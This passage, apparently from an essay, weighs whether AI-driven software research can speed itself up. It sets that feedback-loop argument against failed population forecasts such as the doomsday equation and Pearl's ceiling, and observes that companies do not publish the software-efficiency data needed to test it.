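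The argument from r does not depend on the long historical record, including estimates of ancient populations, because estimates of r use software data from recent decades. These papers cite Kremer's model of people and ideas as an earlier use of similar mathematics, and a bad forecast from that model is not evidence about language models. Good's missed dates are not evidence against the feedback loop either, because they concerned when the first ultraintelligent machine would arrive, not what it would do.

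The population record is still a warning about feedback loops in general. Thorstad cites the 2026 doomsday date as an example of rapid growth that people wrongly expected to last. The equation failed because people changed a link that it assumed would hold. The AI loop also depends on links that people can change. Companies decide how much compute to use for research, governments can restrict it, and local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. An estimate of r from past software progress does not account for any of these.

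Forecasts of a ceiling have also failed. Pearl estimated a limit for the American population by fitting a curve to data from before growth had levelled off, and the population later passed it. A claim that AI software must be close to its limit would need better evidence than the fact that growth eventually ends.

The feedback argument has not yet had an out-of-sample test. It predicts that, with r above 1 and AI doing the research, software will improve faster and faster even if chips and staff stay constant. No leading company has held either constant, so every measured improvement reflects rising investment as well as any feedback. As with population, a change would show in the growth rate before the total. For AI, the relevant measure is the doubling time of software efficiency after subtracting the effect of extra chips and staff. The companies that could calculate it do not publish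 the figures.
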